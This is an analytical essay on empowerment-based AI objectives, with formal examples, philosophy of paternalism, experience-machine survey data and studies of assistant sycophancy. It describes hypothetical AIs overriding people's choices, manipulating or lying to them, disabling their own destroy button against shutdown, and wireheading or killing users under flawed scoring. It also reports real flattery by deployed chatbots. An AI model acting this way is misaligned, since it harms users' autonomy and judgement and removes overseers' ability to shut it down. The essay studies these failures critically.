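The figures are illustrative, but changing them seldom helps Mara. If the AI gives the future more weight, with a discount factor of 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.06 per cent. The limit also falls as the number of ordinary outcomes open to her grows. If she had 1,000 instead of eight, one more would add almost nothing to her menu, and the AI would leave the device open only if her chance of taking it was below about 1 in 130,000. In surveys about Nozick's experience machine, far more than 0.3 per cent of people say they would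 enter, so an AI of this kind would probably close the option for many of them.

So the AI permits the device only while it expects hardly anyone to use it. An option that disappears as soon as Mara becomes likely to choose it doesn't seem to be a real opportunity in Sen's sense.

The sum also gives the AI a reason to influence how she thinks about the device. Her score is highest, at 63.4 bits, when the device is available and she is certain never to take it. The AI could achieve this by warning her honestly, but frightening her or lying about the device would raise the score just as much.

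Under Kreps's formula, permanent bliss would add to the value of Mara's menu if it would be best for her under some taste she may come to have, even though choosing it would end all later choice. But to apply the formula, someone would first have to say how good the bliss is.

### Asking twice and then obeying

Heitzig and Potham prove that a robot following their measure would sometimes ask a person to confirm an order, and would then carry it out even if nobody could reverse it. In their example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, but has a 10 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer each time she is asked. The robot decides in advance how many matching answers in a row it needs. If her answers don't match, she has to start again. Each answer delays the robot by one step, which reduces the value of reaching her goal by 1 per cent.

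Let *k* be the number of answers needed, *ε* the chance of a mistake and *γ* the discount for one step, here 0.99. Her discounted chance of getting what she wants is

*C* = *γ*^*k*(1 − *ε*)^*k* / (1 − *γ*^*k*[1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k* − *ε*^*k*]).

| Matching answers needed | Discounted chance of getting what she wants | Chance of ending up with the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.2% |
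| 3 | 0.958 | 0.1% |

The robot does best with two matching answers, so it asks her to confirm once and then acts. If delay harmed her less, it would ask more often. With a discount of 0.01 per cent a step, it would require four matching answers. If her error rate were high enough, it would ask less, because she would often contradict her own correct orders by mistake.

It seems sensible for the AI to ask Mara whether she is sure and then respect her answer, but the proof relies on assumptions that leave out what makes permanent bliss a hard case. It assumes that the robot gives no weight to her power after the present moment. The model also ends when the robot carries out the order, so it includes no later life to score. And the robot can choose only how often to ask, not whether to refuse.

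Heitzig and Potham expect, though they don't prove, that a robot that does care about a person's future power would give her the means to harm herself only if it believed she most probably wouldn't use them. This is much the same condition as the 0.3 per cent limit. Their own formula for long-term power would be stricter still with Mara, because it gives extra weight to a person's worst periods. With the same discount factor and their settings for inequality and uncertainty at 1, the limit is about 0.08 per cent.

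It is also unclear how the robot would estimate Mara's chance of using the device, since it is supposed to form no beliefs about people's actual goals. If it assumed that she pursued one of her nine outcomes at random each day, it would put her chance of choosing bliss at one in nine and close the option at once.

They do formally analyse one irreversible choice, which is whether to destroy the robot. A person has one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it. She can do more with the robot's help, so pausing it lowers her power for a while, and destroying it lowers her power permanently. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button, and it leaves the pause button working unless she would pause it too often or lose too much power by doing so. In their numerical example, she has a power of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it. By their formulas, the robot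 would then leave the destroy button working only if the chance of her pressing it was below roughly one in a thousand at each step.

Heitzig and Potham also mention using power as a limit instead of a target. The robot would help its user with whatever she seemed to want, unless it expected humanity's combined power to fall below its present level in the long run. Mara could then enter the device only if other people gained enough power to offset her loss. Suppose 1,000 people can each reach eight goals, and entering the device would leave Mara with one. With the inequality setting at 1, the other 999 would make up for her loss if they could each reach about 8.06. The robot could therefore help her if society was getting richer but not if it was stagnant, and it is hard to see why her right to decide should depend on that.

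### Children, vows and a voluntary death

People often give up options for good reasons. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes this as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. In its example, a family that decides to have a child will have far fewer holiday destinations to choose from, but nobody wants an AI that stops people from having children.

A longer time horizon might solve the problem in this case, because a family can do things that a childless couple can't. But few parents have children in order to increase their options, and an AI shouldn't have to find a net gain in bits before it stops interfering. Longer horizons don't help with vows. A nun who takes her final vows means to rule out other lives, and any promise has to rule out some options. Smaller commitments also rule out options for a few hours, as when a tourist boards a submarine or a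 protester ties herself to a tree.

In an online debate about empowerment as a goal for AI, a critic raised a harder case: someone who has spent 500 years climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and who then decides that she has had enough and wants to die. An AI that maximised her empowerment would always oppose this. A defender of the goal accepted that conclusion and thought it was right. He gave the example of Bob, who is happy until a cosmic ray causes a small brain tumour that makes him suicidal. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted the AI to keep him alive, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure. The defender argued that suicidal people are suffering, and that nearly all of them would choose to end it without dying if they believed they could.

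This is a strong argument for trying to prevent suicide as we know it, since a suicidal crisis often passes and treatment often helps. But it relies on there being a cause that Bob would disown and a remedy that he would accept. Neither the woman of 500 nor Mara is ill or in pain, so the only thing to cure is the decision itself. The critic also pointed out that the problem extends to choices other than death. If a person has to overpower the AI or bargain with it to end her options, she will have to do the same whenever she wants to reduce them, because the AI always prefers more options to fewer.

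### Selling oneself into slavery

Philosophers have argued about a similar choice, selling oneself into slavery, since John Stuart Mill discussed it in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may restrict a competent adult's liberty only to prevent harm to others, not for that person's own good. Yet he agreed with the law of his day that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should have no force. He argued that we let people run their own lives out of regard for their liberty. Since a man who sells himself gives up all later use of that liberty, Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free".

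Mill's reason seems to apply to Mara, who would make no more choices after this one. But he used it for the extreme case of someone giving up all their liberty. If an AI instead measured people's later liberty and blocked any choice that reduced it on balance, it would again discourage people from becoming parents or nuns.

Richard Arneson, in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), replied by distinguishing a person's freedom from her autonomy. Her freedom is the range of things she can do, and she is autonomous if her life follows her own voluntary choices. Someone who knowingly gives up her freedom can do less afterwards, but she is living as she chose. On this view, an AI that kept Mara out of the device would preserve her freedom by overriding her autonomy. Arneson later came to defend certain kinds of paternalism.

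Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), compared a person's authority over her own life to a nation's sovereignty over its territory, and thought her authority covered even irreversible choices. He would let others step in only when a choice was not voluntary enough, for example because she was misinformed, under pressure or mentally ill. He thought the law could still refuse to recognise slavery contracts, because officials cannot reliably tell whether such a choice is voluntary, and a mistake would be terrible.

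A capable AI might be much better than a court at judging whether Mara had understood the device and chosen it freely, which would weaken Feinberg's reason for refusing her. But the AI might also have built the device, described it to her and shaped her opinions for years, so it would be a poor judge of whether anyone had pressured her. Under Feinberg's approach, someone independent would have to check.

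Some philosophers think Mara may make this choice because her options belong to her, and she may give them up just as the owner of a painting may burn it. Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that he believed a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. In the same book, he argued that we would have good reason not to enter the experience machine. He could consistently have held that Mara was making a serious mistake and that nobody had the right to stop her.

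Unlike the bliss device, a slave contract holds a man because other people enforce it, by bringing him back if he changes his mind. Mill thought the law was right not to enforce such contracts, but he did not propose to stop anyone from serving a master for as long as they liked. His argument gives the AI a reason to let Mara leave the device, but it doesn't show that the AI should stop her from entering it.

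Refusing to help someone is also different from stopping them. An AI that declined to build the device would interfere with Mara much less than one that broke into her house and dismantled a device she had built. The difference shrinks if people come to depend on AI for almost everything they make, because a refusal would then work much like a ban.

### Is the capability approach paternalist?

Capability theorists usually say they avoid paternalism because they give people opportunities and let each person decide what to do with them. In *Capability Paternalism*, Claassen (2014) argues that the approach calls for paternalism to the extent that it requires governments to promote particular functionings instead of the matching capabilities. Nussbaum treats such cases as exceptions. Claassen uses her statements about them to derive five categories in which a capability theory can hardly avoid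 promoting functionings.

Protecting even a competent adult's capabilities can require insisting on a functioning, because capabilities last only if people keep living in ways that maintain them. To protect what Mara will be able to do next year, an AI has to insist that she keep living outside the device this year. Nussbaum leaves open whether to allow people to destroy their own capabilities, so her theory doesn't settle whether the AI should protect Mara's future capabilities or respect her choice to enter the device.

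Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, distinguishes three accounts of how functionings and capabilities are related, which lead to different degrees of paternalism. Capability theorists seem to move between these accounts, he argues, because they emphasise capabilities when they worry about paternalism, and functionings when they worry about valuing opportunities apart from what people do with them. A fourth account adds that freedom has value whatever it is the freedom to do, and he thinks only this account would remove all traces of paternalism.

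This addition would stop an AI from deciding that Mara's library matters and her washing powder doesn't. But if the AI was also trying to maximise freedom, the addition would give it more reason to keep her out of the device, since every option she would lose would now have value. An AI that respected Mara by not judging her options might still not respect her choice to give them up.

In *Policy without Paternalism*, Begon (2013) suggests treating capabilities as opportunities to exercise control in certain areas of life, and tests the idea on hard cases, including voluntary slavery. Mara exercises control when she chooses the device but has none afterwards, so a designer who adopted this idea would still need to say whether one large act of control can justify losing all later control.

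The dilemma is worst when designers make Mara's options something for the AI to maximise. If they instead gave the AI a rule against taking away people's options, it could let Mara give up her own without breaking the rule. But an AI with only this rule would also do nothing if a company persuaded half a city to buy permanent bliss. To guard against that, designers could also require the AI to check that people were choosing freely, which is close to Feinberg's position.

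### Delays, renewable terms and bliss that leaves people able to act

Laws on assisted dying already deal with a choice that nobody can reverse. Oregon, for example, allows it only for people with a terminal illness, who must make two spoken requests to a doctor, normally 15 days apart, and also a written one. The wait gives a person's mood time to change, which Heitzig and Potham's confirmations don't. Their proof treats each mistake as independent of the last, but if Mara is in despair for a week, she will give the same answer however often the AI asks her that afternoon, so the requests need to be further apart.

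A delay would barely raise the limit that an AI still maximising the sum of Mara's empowerment would put on her chance of choosing the device. If she had to wait 20 periods between choosing it and entering it, the limit would rise only from 0.3 to about 0.8 per cent. It would work better to require the AI to wait before helping her. No formula gives the right length for the wait, but a year seems little to ask for a decision about the rest of her life.

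Another possibility is a device that provides bliss for a year, then returns Mara to her ordinary state of mind so she can decide whether she wants another year. This follows Mill's argument closely, since she may go in but the arrangement isn't binding. Many societies treat vows in a similar way. People marry or join a religious order for life, and mean it, but the law lets them leave. Mara would lose only the guarantee of never being asked again. She might value that guarantee, but it seems a small thing to give up for protection against a mistake that could last for decades.

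It is hard to choose when to ask Mara. If the AI asks while she is still in bliss, the device may have removed her wish to leave, so the AI will learn very little from her answer. If it asks just after the bliss stops, she may find ordinary life so dull by comparison that she would agree to anything. The patient who couldn't stop using her brain stimulator demanded it back soon after giving it up. A month outside might be long enough for Mara to judge fairly, or it might make her miserable, which she would reasonably resent.

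An AI that maximised empowerment would object even to short terms in the device. One period there would reduce her empowerment by 2.85 bits, so the AI would keep offering the device only if her chance of choosing it in any period was below about 6 per cent. By the same reasoning, it would discourage sleep if sleep did not enable people to do more the next day.

The most attractive compromise is a kind of bliss that doesn't stop people from acting. The philosopher David Pearce, who wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), has long argued for raising everyone's mood while keeping the differences between better and worse experiences. Suppose Mara's eight ordinary outcomes now feel like a 2 to a 6 on a scale of 10, and a treatment raises them to between 7 and 9. She would still have 3 bits of choice and would still rather see her sister than do her tax return. The experiments on rats that separated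 "wanting" from "liking" give some reason to think that pleasure need not interfere with motivation, though nobody knows whether a human brain could sustain both for a lifetime.

A strict hedonist would still prefer 10 for every outcome, which would leave Mara no reason to do one thing instead of another. Others might miss grief, which Nussbaum counts among the things people should be able to feel. But this treatment would probably give most people tempted by the permanent device much of what they wanted, without taking away anything they could do. An AI scored only on Mara's options would have no reason to look for such a treatment.

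## The objection that options leave out how life feels

Mara's neighbour Ines can take the same eight actions as Mara can on an ordinary day, and they work just as reliably. She also has a burning pain in her back whatever she does. Over the years she has learned to work, travel and see her friends in spite of it, so it doesn't stop her from doing anything. Each woman has eight options, 3 bits of empowerment and 3 bits of goal-attainment power. If Ines divides her days among the eight outcomes as Mara does, her effective empowerment is the same too. An AI that scored itself by any of these measures would have no reason to cure her pain.

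An AI that maximised Ines's empowerment might even have a reason to leave her in pain. Suppose a painkiller would relieve her completely but make her too drowsy to drive, which would rule out one of her eight outcomes. Her empowerment would fall from 3 bits to log₂ 7, or about 2.81, so the AI would keep the painkiller from her.

Defenders of option measures can reply that most pain does limit people. Chronic pain disrupts sleep and concentration, and severe depression can make it hard to get out of bed, so an AI that aimed to give people more options would treat both. But once Ines could do everything that Mara can, that aim would give the AI no reason to treat her remaining pain.

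Recording pain as part of each outcome doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the measure distinguishes a painful afternoon in the library from a painless one. Before a cure, Ines can reach eight painful outcomes, and afterwards she can reach eight painless ones, so she scores 3 bits both times. A switch that let her turn the pain on and off would give her 16 outcomes, or 4 bits. The switch would score higher than the cure because the measure counts painful and painless outcomes equally.

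Kreps's formula can take the pain into account, because somebody has to say how good each outcome would be for Ines. But an AI might not discover the pain by watching her choose. If the pain takes 3 points off every outcome, it also takes 3 points off every menu, and Ines ranks the menus as she would without it. Her choices would reveal the pain only if some of the menus included relief. Nussbaum's list does better, since it explicitly includes being able to avoid useless pain.

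### Why a hedonist values options

A hedonist would explain what went wrong by saying that options matter because they usually lead to good experiences. Someone who can choose among several jobs can avoid the one she would hate, and knowing that she could leave may make her less anxious even if she stays. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, theories of this kind hold that even winning a Nobel Prize makes a person's life better only because of its effects on her experience, such as the pleasure it causes. On this view, options, like money, are a rough guide to how well someone is doing, and a poor one when she can't turn them into anything she enjoys.

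The explanation also accounts for our reluctance to lose options we never use. If keeping options open has usually helped us, we may have come to value them for their own sake, as a miser values coins. The hedonist concludes that an AI should aim directly at good experience, and will therefore approve of the bliss device as well as the painkiller. But the case of Ines shows only that feeling matters. Someone can think that the AI should cure her and still object to its locking Mara in bliss.

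The philosopher L. W. Sumner, though not a hedonist, criticised Sen in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He argued that a theory of welfare must explain why something is good for the person whose life it is. He thought that an objective list of functionings fails this test because it counts them towards her welfare whatever she thinks or feels about them. In *Utility and Capability* (2006), he argues that Sen's theory and John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism each have a subjective and an objective reading, and that once we read both the same way, they differ much less than they seem to.

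The choice of reading matters for Ines. If the functionings that count are the ones she values, freedom from pain will probably count for a lot, and measuring her capabilities will come close to measuring how satisfied she is. If someone else chooses the functionings, her pain counts only if that person includes freedom from pain.

Sumner adds that the two theories need not be rivals, because they serve different purposes. Robeyns makes a similar distinction in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*. Philosophers usually ask how well a person's life is going, while a government may have to limit itself to giving her opportunities for wellbeing, out of respect for her autonomy. An AI might have to do the same. That would be a reason for it to let Ines decide about her own treatment, but not a reason to conclude that she is doing as well as Mara.

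In his 1996 book, Sumner proposed that a person's life goes well for her when she is satisfied with it, provided that she is well informed and her satisfaction is autonomous, meaning roughly that nobody manipulated her into it. On this account, the pain makes Ines worse off if it makes her less satisfied, and Mara's contentment in the unlocked device doesn't count, because the device produced it. We can therefore make a person's own experience of her life central to welfare and still reject some forms of wireheading. But Sumner then needs to distinguish good influences on people's wishes from bad ones, which was also the difficulty with repairing option measures.

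### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine is the best-known argument that how life feels is not all that matters. In the version from *The Examined Life* (1989), you can connect for life to a machine that will give you any experiences you want, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you. You won't remember connecting. Everybody else can connect too, so nobody needs you to stay behind. Nozick thought we would have good reason to refuse, because we want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with something deeper than a man-made reality.

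If pleasure were all that mattered to people, they should accept the offer. Most refuse, and Nozick's supporters think the best explanation is that living in contact with reality is good for us in itself. The argument supports Sen's value claim in a way that the example of the exploited worker could not, because nobody in the machine is ill, tired or poor. But it fails if there is a better explanation of why people refuse.

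Nozick's argument doesn't favour every option measure. Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment by what the agent perceives, so a simulation that responded reliably to Mara's actions could give her at least as many bits of empowerment as the real world. A designer who agreed with Nozick would have to require that her actions affect something outside the machine.

### People who are already inside

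In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested another explanation, that people don't want to leave the life they know, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an irrational preference for things as they are status quo bias. De Brigard reversed Nozick's choice. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door and explains that your entire life has been a computer program. He apologises for the mistake and asks whether you want him to unplug you. If you stay, you will forget that he came.

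Weijers (2018) reports in *Experience Machine Experiments* that De Brigard divided 72 students into three equal groups and gave each group different information about life outside the machine.

| Life outside the machine | Students who would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| No description | 11 of 24 (46%) |

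The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13 per cent of people chose reality in De Brigard's test, but that figure comes from the prison version. Someone who values reality might still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The version that doesn't describe life outside is a fairer comparison with Nozick's, and a narrow majority of people given that version chose to leave. There were only 24 of them, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about a third to nearly three-quarters. When De Brigard added that life outside was nothing like the life people had known, 59 per cent chose to stay. Basil Smith (2011) put a similar choice to a more varied group of people in two countries, and 71 per cent chose to stay.

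Monaco is the most revealing case because leaving would have given the students a life that was both real and luxurious, yet half of them stayed. Neither Nozick's supporters nor hedonists can easily explain this, since people who cared only about pleasure would presumably have chosen the luxurious life. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, still thinks that status quo bias and a dislike of risk may explain such choices.

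In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove the bias step by step. When 79 students considered Nozick's original offer, only 16 per cent preferred the machine. Removing distracting details from the story raised this share by 16 percentage points, and asking students to choose for a stranger instead of themselves raised it by another 12. In the last version, the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed himself most there. That added 12 more points, bringing the share to 55 per cent. Weijers concludes that this version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters. Choosing for a stranger may also introduce its own bias, because people who don't know what he hopes to do with his life may think first of his comfort.

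Smith had objected that De Brigard's students would lose their friends and families by leaving, which is a good reason to stay and need not be a bias. In the 2018 study, Weijers tested how much such relationships matter. He asked 140 adults in the United States whether it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine, where they would meet improved copies of the people they loved. Forty-two per cent said yes. He then told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already accepted places in their own machines, so that staying out would not allow contact with them. In this group, 68 per cent said yes.

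So part of what looks like love of reality seems to be love of particular people. This gives hedonists little support, because the copies would have been more enjoyable company than the originals. It fits Nussbaum's view that affiliation is important in its own right. It also suggests that an AI could make the machine more attractive by persuading a person's friends to enter it first.

In the first of these surveys, people who had felt depressed for more of the previous week were more likely to choose the machine. Weijers warns that he tested many possible influences without correcting for the number of tests, so this link may be due to chance. If it is real, it fits the case of Ines, since someone who feels terrible has more reason to give up other things to feel better.

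### A pill, and pleasure with nothing else

Unlike all these machines, the bliss device supplies only pleasure, without a simulated life. Two other studies come closer to it. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick’s experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill that makes people feel much better but leaves them in the ordinary world. Twenty-nine per cent said they would use the machine, and 53 per cent said they would take the pill. The pill resembles the mood-raising treatment that Pearce hopes for.

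Inglis (2021) asked students at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being was connected to a machine that gave a constant heroin-like high and nothing else. Only 5.3 per cent thought it was a good future that we should want to bring about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people may have imagined boredom or squalor that the story ruled out, and that asking about everyone invites moral judgements that asking about one person's welfare does not. These results still suggest that most people don't much like the idea of an AI that gives everyone bliss and takes away everything else, even though many would accept good feelings that came with a real life, or at least a convincing copy of one.

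Surveys can't show whether hedonism is true, since a majority may be wrong about what is good for them. They matter more to a designer who doesn't want to force one answer on everybody. If about 42 per cent of people would choose a simulated life and 58 per cent would refuse it, an AI that imposed either choice would go against the judgement of many people.

### Do more options make people happier?

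The objection would matter less in practice if giving people more options nearly always made them feel better. In *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* (2008), Ronald Inglehart and colleagues studied national surveys taken between 1981 and 2007. Happiness had risen in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data to show a trend. Respondents also reported how much free choice and control they felt they had over their lives. The researchers' statistical models suggested that economic growth, democracy and tolerance had increased this feeling of freedom, which had in turn made people happier. Robeyns describes compatible results from the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven, who multiplies a country's life expectancy by its average life satisfaction. Political freedom and the rule of law are among the predictors of a high score.

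Other researchers have measured capabilities more directly. In *The Development of Capability Indicators* (2009), Paul Anand and colleagues wrote a long questionnaire based on Nussbaum's list of capabilities and found that people's answers about many areas of life were linked to how satisfied they were. Others later developed the OCAP-18 from this questionnaire.

Options and happiness also do not always go together. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers reported in 2009 that women in the United States had become less happy since the 1970s, both in absolute terms and compared with men, although they had gained many opportunities at work and in education. *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* gives two smaller examples. Better childcare can greatly expand what parents can do but hardly shows up in their overall life satisfaction. Many graduates also choose to write a doctoral thesis, although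 few would say that writing it makes them happy.

The correlations are hard to interpret. A cheerful person may feel free because she is cheerful, and a well-run country may give its citizens both more freedom and better hospitals. Most of these surveys also ask people how free they feel, so an AI could raise both perceived freedom and satisfaction without giving anyone new options.

Even proof that options cause happiness would not settle the main disagreement. A hedonist values options because she expects them to make people happier. Sen can expect the same while believing that options also matter when they have no such effect. The two sides disagree only about cases where more options do not make people happier, and we can learn little about those cases from a correlation between options and happiness.

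### When a longer menu feels worse

More options may sometimes make people feel worse. In an experiment from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a jam-tasting table in a grocery shop. When the table had 6 jams, 30 per cent of the shoppers who stopped went on to buy one, compared with 3 per cent when it had 24. Psychologists call this choice overload, and some popular writers took it as evidence that modern life offers too much choice.

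Later experiments often failed to find the effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* by Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants. The average effect was close to zero, but the results varied widely, with longer menus helping in some experiments and doing harm in others. *Choice Overload* by Alexander Chernev and colleagues (2015) examined the causes of this variation using 99 results from about 7,000 participants. The researchers found that a long menu is more likely to cause trouble when the options are hard to compare, when the decision is difficult (for example because time is short), or when people don't know what they want. They also found that it matters whether people intend to choose or are only browsing.

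These were mostly small decisions about consumer goods, so they are weak evidence about long menus of careers or medical treatments. But people choosing a career or treatment often don't know what they want and find the options hard to compare, so a careful designer would expect overload there. Heitzig and Potham's best menu size wouldn't prevent it, because their calculation counts only the mistakes people make. A patient may pick the right treatment from a list of 19 and still worry that one of the other 18 was better.

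### Adding happiness to the target

Capability theorists can reply that Sen counted happiness as one functioning among many. Robeyns quotes his 2008 remark that "being happy is a momentous achievement in itself". She points out that some capability studies already include questions about mental health, such as whether people have felt worthless during the past week. Ines would score lower than Mara on such a measure, and curing Ines would raise her score.

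It would also give the AI some credit for producing pleasure, so a designer would need a cap like the one Sen's approach allows. If the AI got no credit for raising anyone's mood above 7 out of 10, it would have no incentive to supply endless bliss. But it might still use electrodes to take people from 5 to 7 if that was easier than helping them find better jobs. And if it learned about moods from what people told it, it might learn to flatter them, as chatbots trained on user ratings sometimes do.

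Robeyns also suggests comparing people's circumstances with how they feel about them. For example, fear of crime can rise while crime falls, and a government that noticed this might publicise the drop in crime or address the fear directly. An AI could use such gaps to decide whom to ask. If it saw that Ines had the same options as Mara but was far less satisfied, it could ask her what was wrong. As long as it was not rewarded for closing the gap, it would have no incentive to close it by changing her mood.

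A designer could count the capability to be happy, which Sen also mentioned, instead of happiness itself. The AI would then have to make relief available to Ines, and she could decide whether to use it. But a pleasure switch beside every bed would also give everyone the capability to be happy, and the rats that pressed a lever thousands of times an hour suggest that people might keep pressing the switch without the AI forcing them. To prevent this, a designer could count only sources of happiness that people can stop using and that leave their other options intact.

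### A limit on suffering

A designer could also leave happiness out of the target and add only a penalty for suffering. Let *E* be a person's empowerment in bits, and let *F* be how she feels on a scale from 0 to 10. If *f* is the lowest acceptable feeling and *λ* (lambda) is the number of bits that each point below it costs, her score is

*E* − *λ* × max(0, *f* − *F*).

Suppose *f* is 5 and *λ* is 1. Ines's feeling is 2, so she scores 3 − 3 = 0. The painkiller that stops her from driving would raise her feeling to 6 and her score to 2.81, so the AI would now give it to her. Mara scores 3 whether her feeling is 6 or 10, and locking her in bliss would lower her score to 0. The AI therefore has no reason to wirehead anyone who feels tolerably well.

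The AI would again have an incentive to wirehead people who feel terrible and whom nothing else can help. Someone with Mara's options who felt like a 1 would score 3 − 4 = −1, so the AI could raise her score to 0 by locking her in the bliss device. With these settings, it would do this to anyone with eight options who felt worse than a 2. But a person with only two options has just 1 bit to lose, and the AI would lock her in if she felt worse than a 4. The measure would protect people least when they had the fewest options. Lowering *λ* to 0.6 would remove the incentive for anyone with eight options, but not for the person with two.

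The penalty also creates a danger worse than wireheading. A dead person has no options and feels no pain, so if the AI counted her suffering as zero, she would score 0 as well. By this formula, killing the woman who felt like a 1 would be as good as giving her the device, and better than leaving her as she was. A designer who added the penalty would also need a rule against killing.

Doctors already face a version of this choice when only sedation will relieve a dying patient's pain. They may sedate her, sometimes until she is unconscious, but they normally seek her consent or her family's and aim for the lightest sedation that works. Designers could have an AI follow the same practice by scoring it on whether people have access to relief they can start and stop, and by forbidding it to impose relief on anyone able to decide. A widow who would rather grieve could then refuse relief, and Ines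 could save her painkillers for days when she didn't need to drive.

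## What deployed assistants show about satisfaction and agency

Companies that run chatbots already collect a rough measure of user satisfaction. Users can rate responses with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and developers can use these ratings in training. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people often approve of answers that may weaken their own judgement. The ratings are easy to collect, but they may not reliably show whether an assistant helps people run their own lives, so measuring people's options may still be necessary.

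### An update that test users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too flattering. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

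User approval misled OpenAI twice. In training the update, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' reaction. In the shorter post, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

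OpenAI gave no figures and changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. User feedback after the launch also helped alert the company to its mistake. OpenAI did not report how the flattery affected users.

### Flattery in controlled experiments

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattery affects people who have quarrelled with someone. They first measured how often assistants take the user's side, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong. The 11 language models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average.

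The researchers then ran three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined that they were the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either defended their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants chatted with an assistant for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had instructed the assistant to treat the participant's behaviour as justified in one group and unjustified in the other. The table compares people who received flattery with those who received criticism.

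| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, replies in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

These percentages are differences in average ratings on seven-point scales. In the live chat, the difference was about one point for being in the right and half a point for willingness to apologise or otherwise make amends. Neither the tone of the reply nor telling people that a human had written it made a significant difference to either result.

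People also preferred the flattering assistant. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants who chatted with it live rated its answers 9 per cent higher than the other group rated the critical assistant's. They also trusted it more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher. Many described it as objective or fair, about as often as the other group described the critical assistant that way.

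But the live chat had no neutral assistant, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Most people would also prefer a flatterer to an assistant told to find their behaviour unacceptable, and they might have liked a balanced assistant as much as the flatterer. Nobody established who was at fault in people's own conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. All the results are answers people gave immediately afterwards, and nobody checked whether they later apologised or used the assistant again.

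The flattery in this study was also far milder than wireheading. It changed one opinion by about a point, through ordinary conversation, and participants could still ignore the assistant or ask a friend. The experiments do resemble the unlocked bliss device in that people kept all their options but became less inclined to use one of them.

For this reason, some formal measures would miss the harm. Suppose Mara has quarrelled with her sister and can either apologise or do nothing, with different results. Her empowerment is 1 bit whatever the assistant tells her. If she would apologise with probability 0.8 after honest advice but 0.5 after flattery, flattery would raise her effective empowerment from 0.72 bits to 1 bit, because her behaviour would become less predictable. Heitzig and Potham's measure could detect the harm, since it depends on what a person would manage to do given her beliefs.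 If Mara wanted to make peace but wrongly believed that her sister owed her an apology, she would be less likely to succeed.

### Conversations that may weaken people's judgement

To find out how often such things happen in ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025 (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

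Being disempowered in this sense is different from having few options. A prisoner who understands her situation and acts on her own values is not disempowered, but a millionaire whom an assistant has misled is. The definition therefore covers cases that empowerment does not. For example, Sharma and colleagues would count Mara as disempowered if the unlocked device replaced her values with its own.

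Conversations seldom reveal what someone truly values, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment instead. One Claude model first filtered out conversations where the question hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. A more capable Claude model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of three risks. Confirming a delusion counted as a severe risk to a person's beliefs. The risk to her values was moderate if she regularly asked Claude to judge right and wrong for her, and the risk to her actions was severe if she handed over many decisions in different areas of life. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

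| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe rating, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Users mostly asked for this kind of help themselves, with questions such as "what should I do?", and usually accepted the answer.

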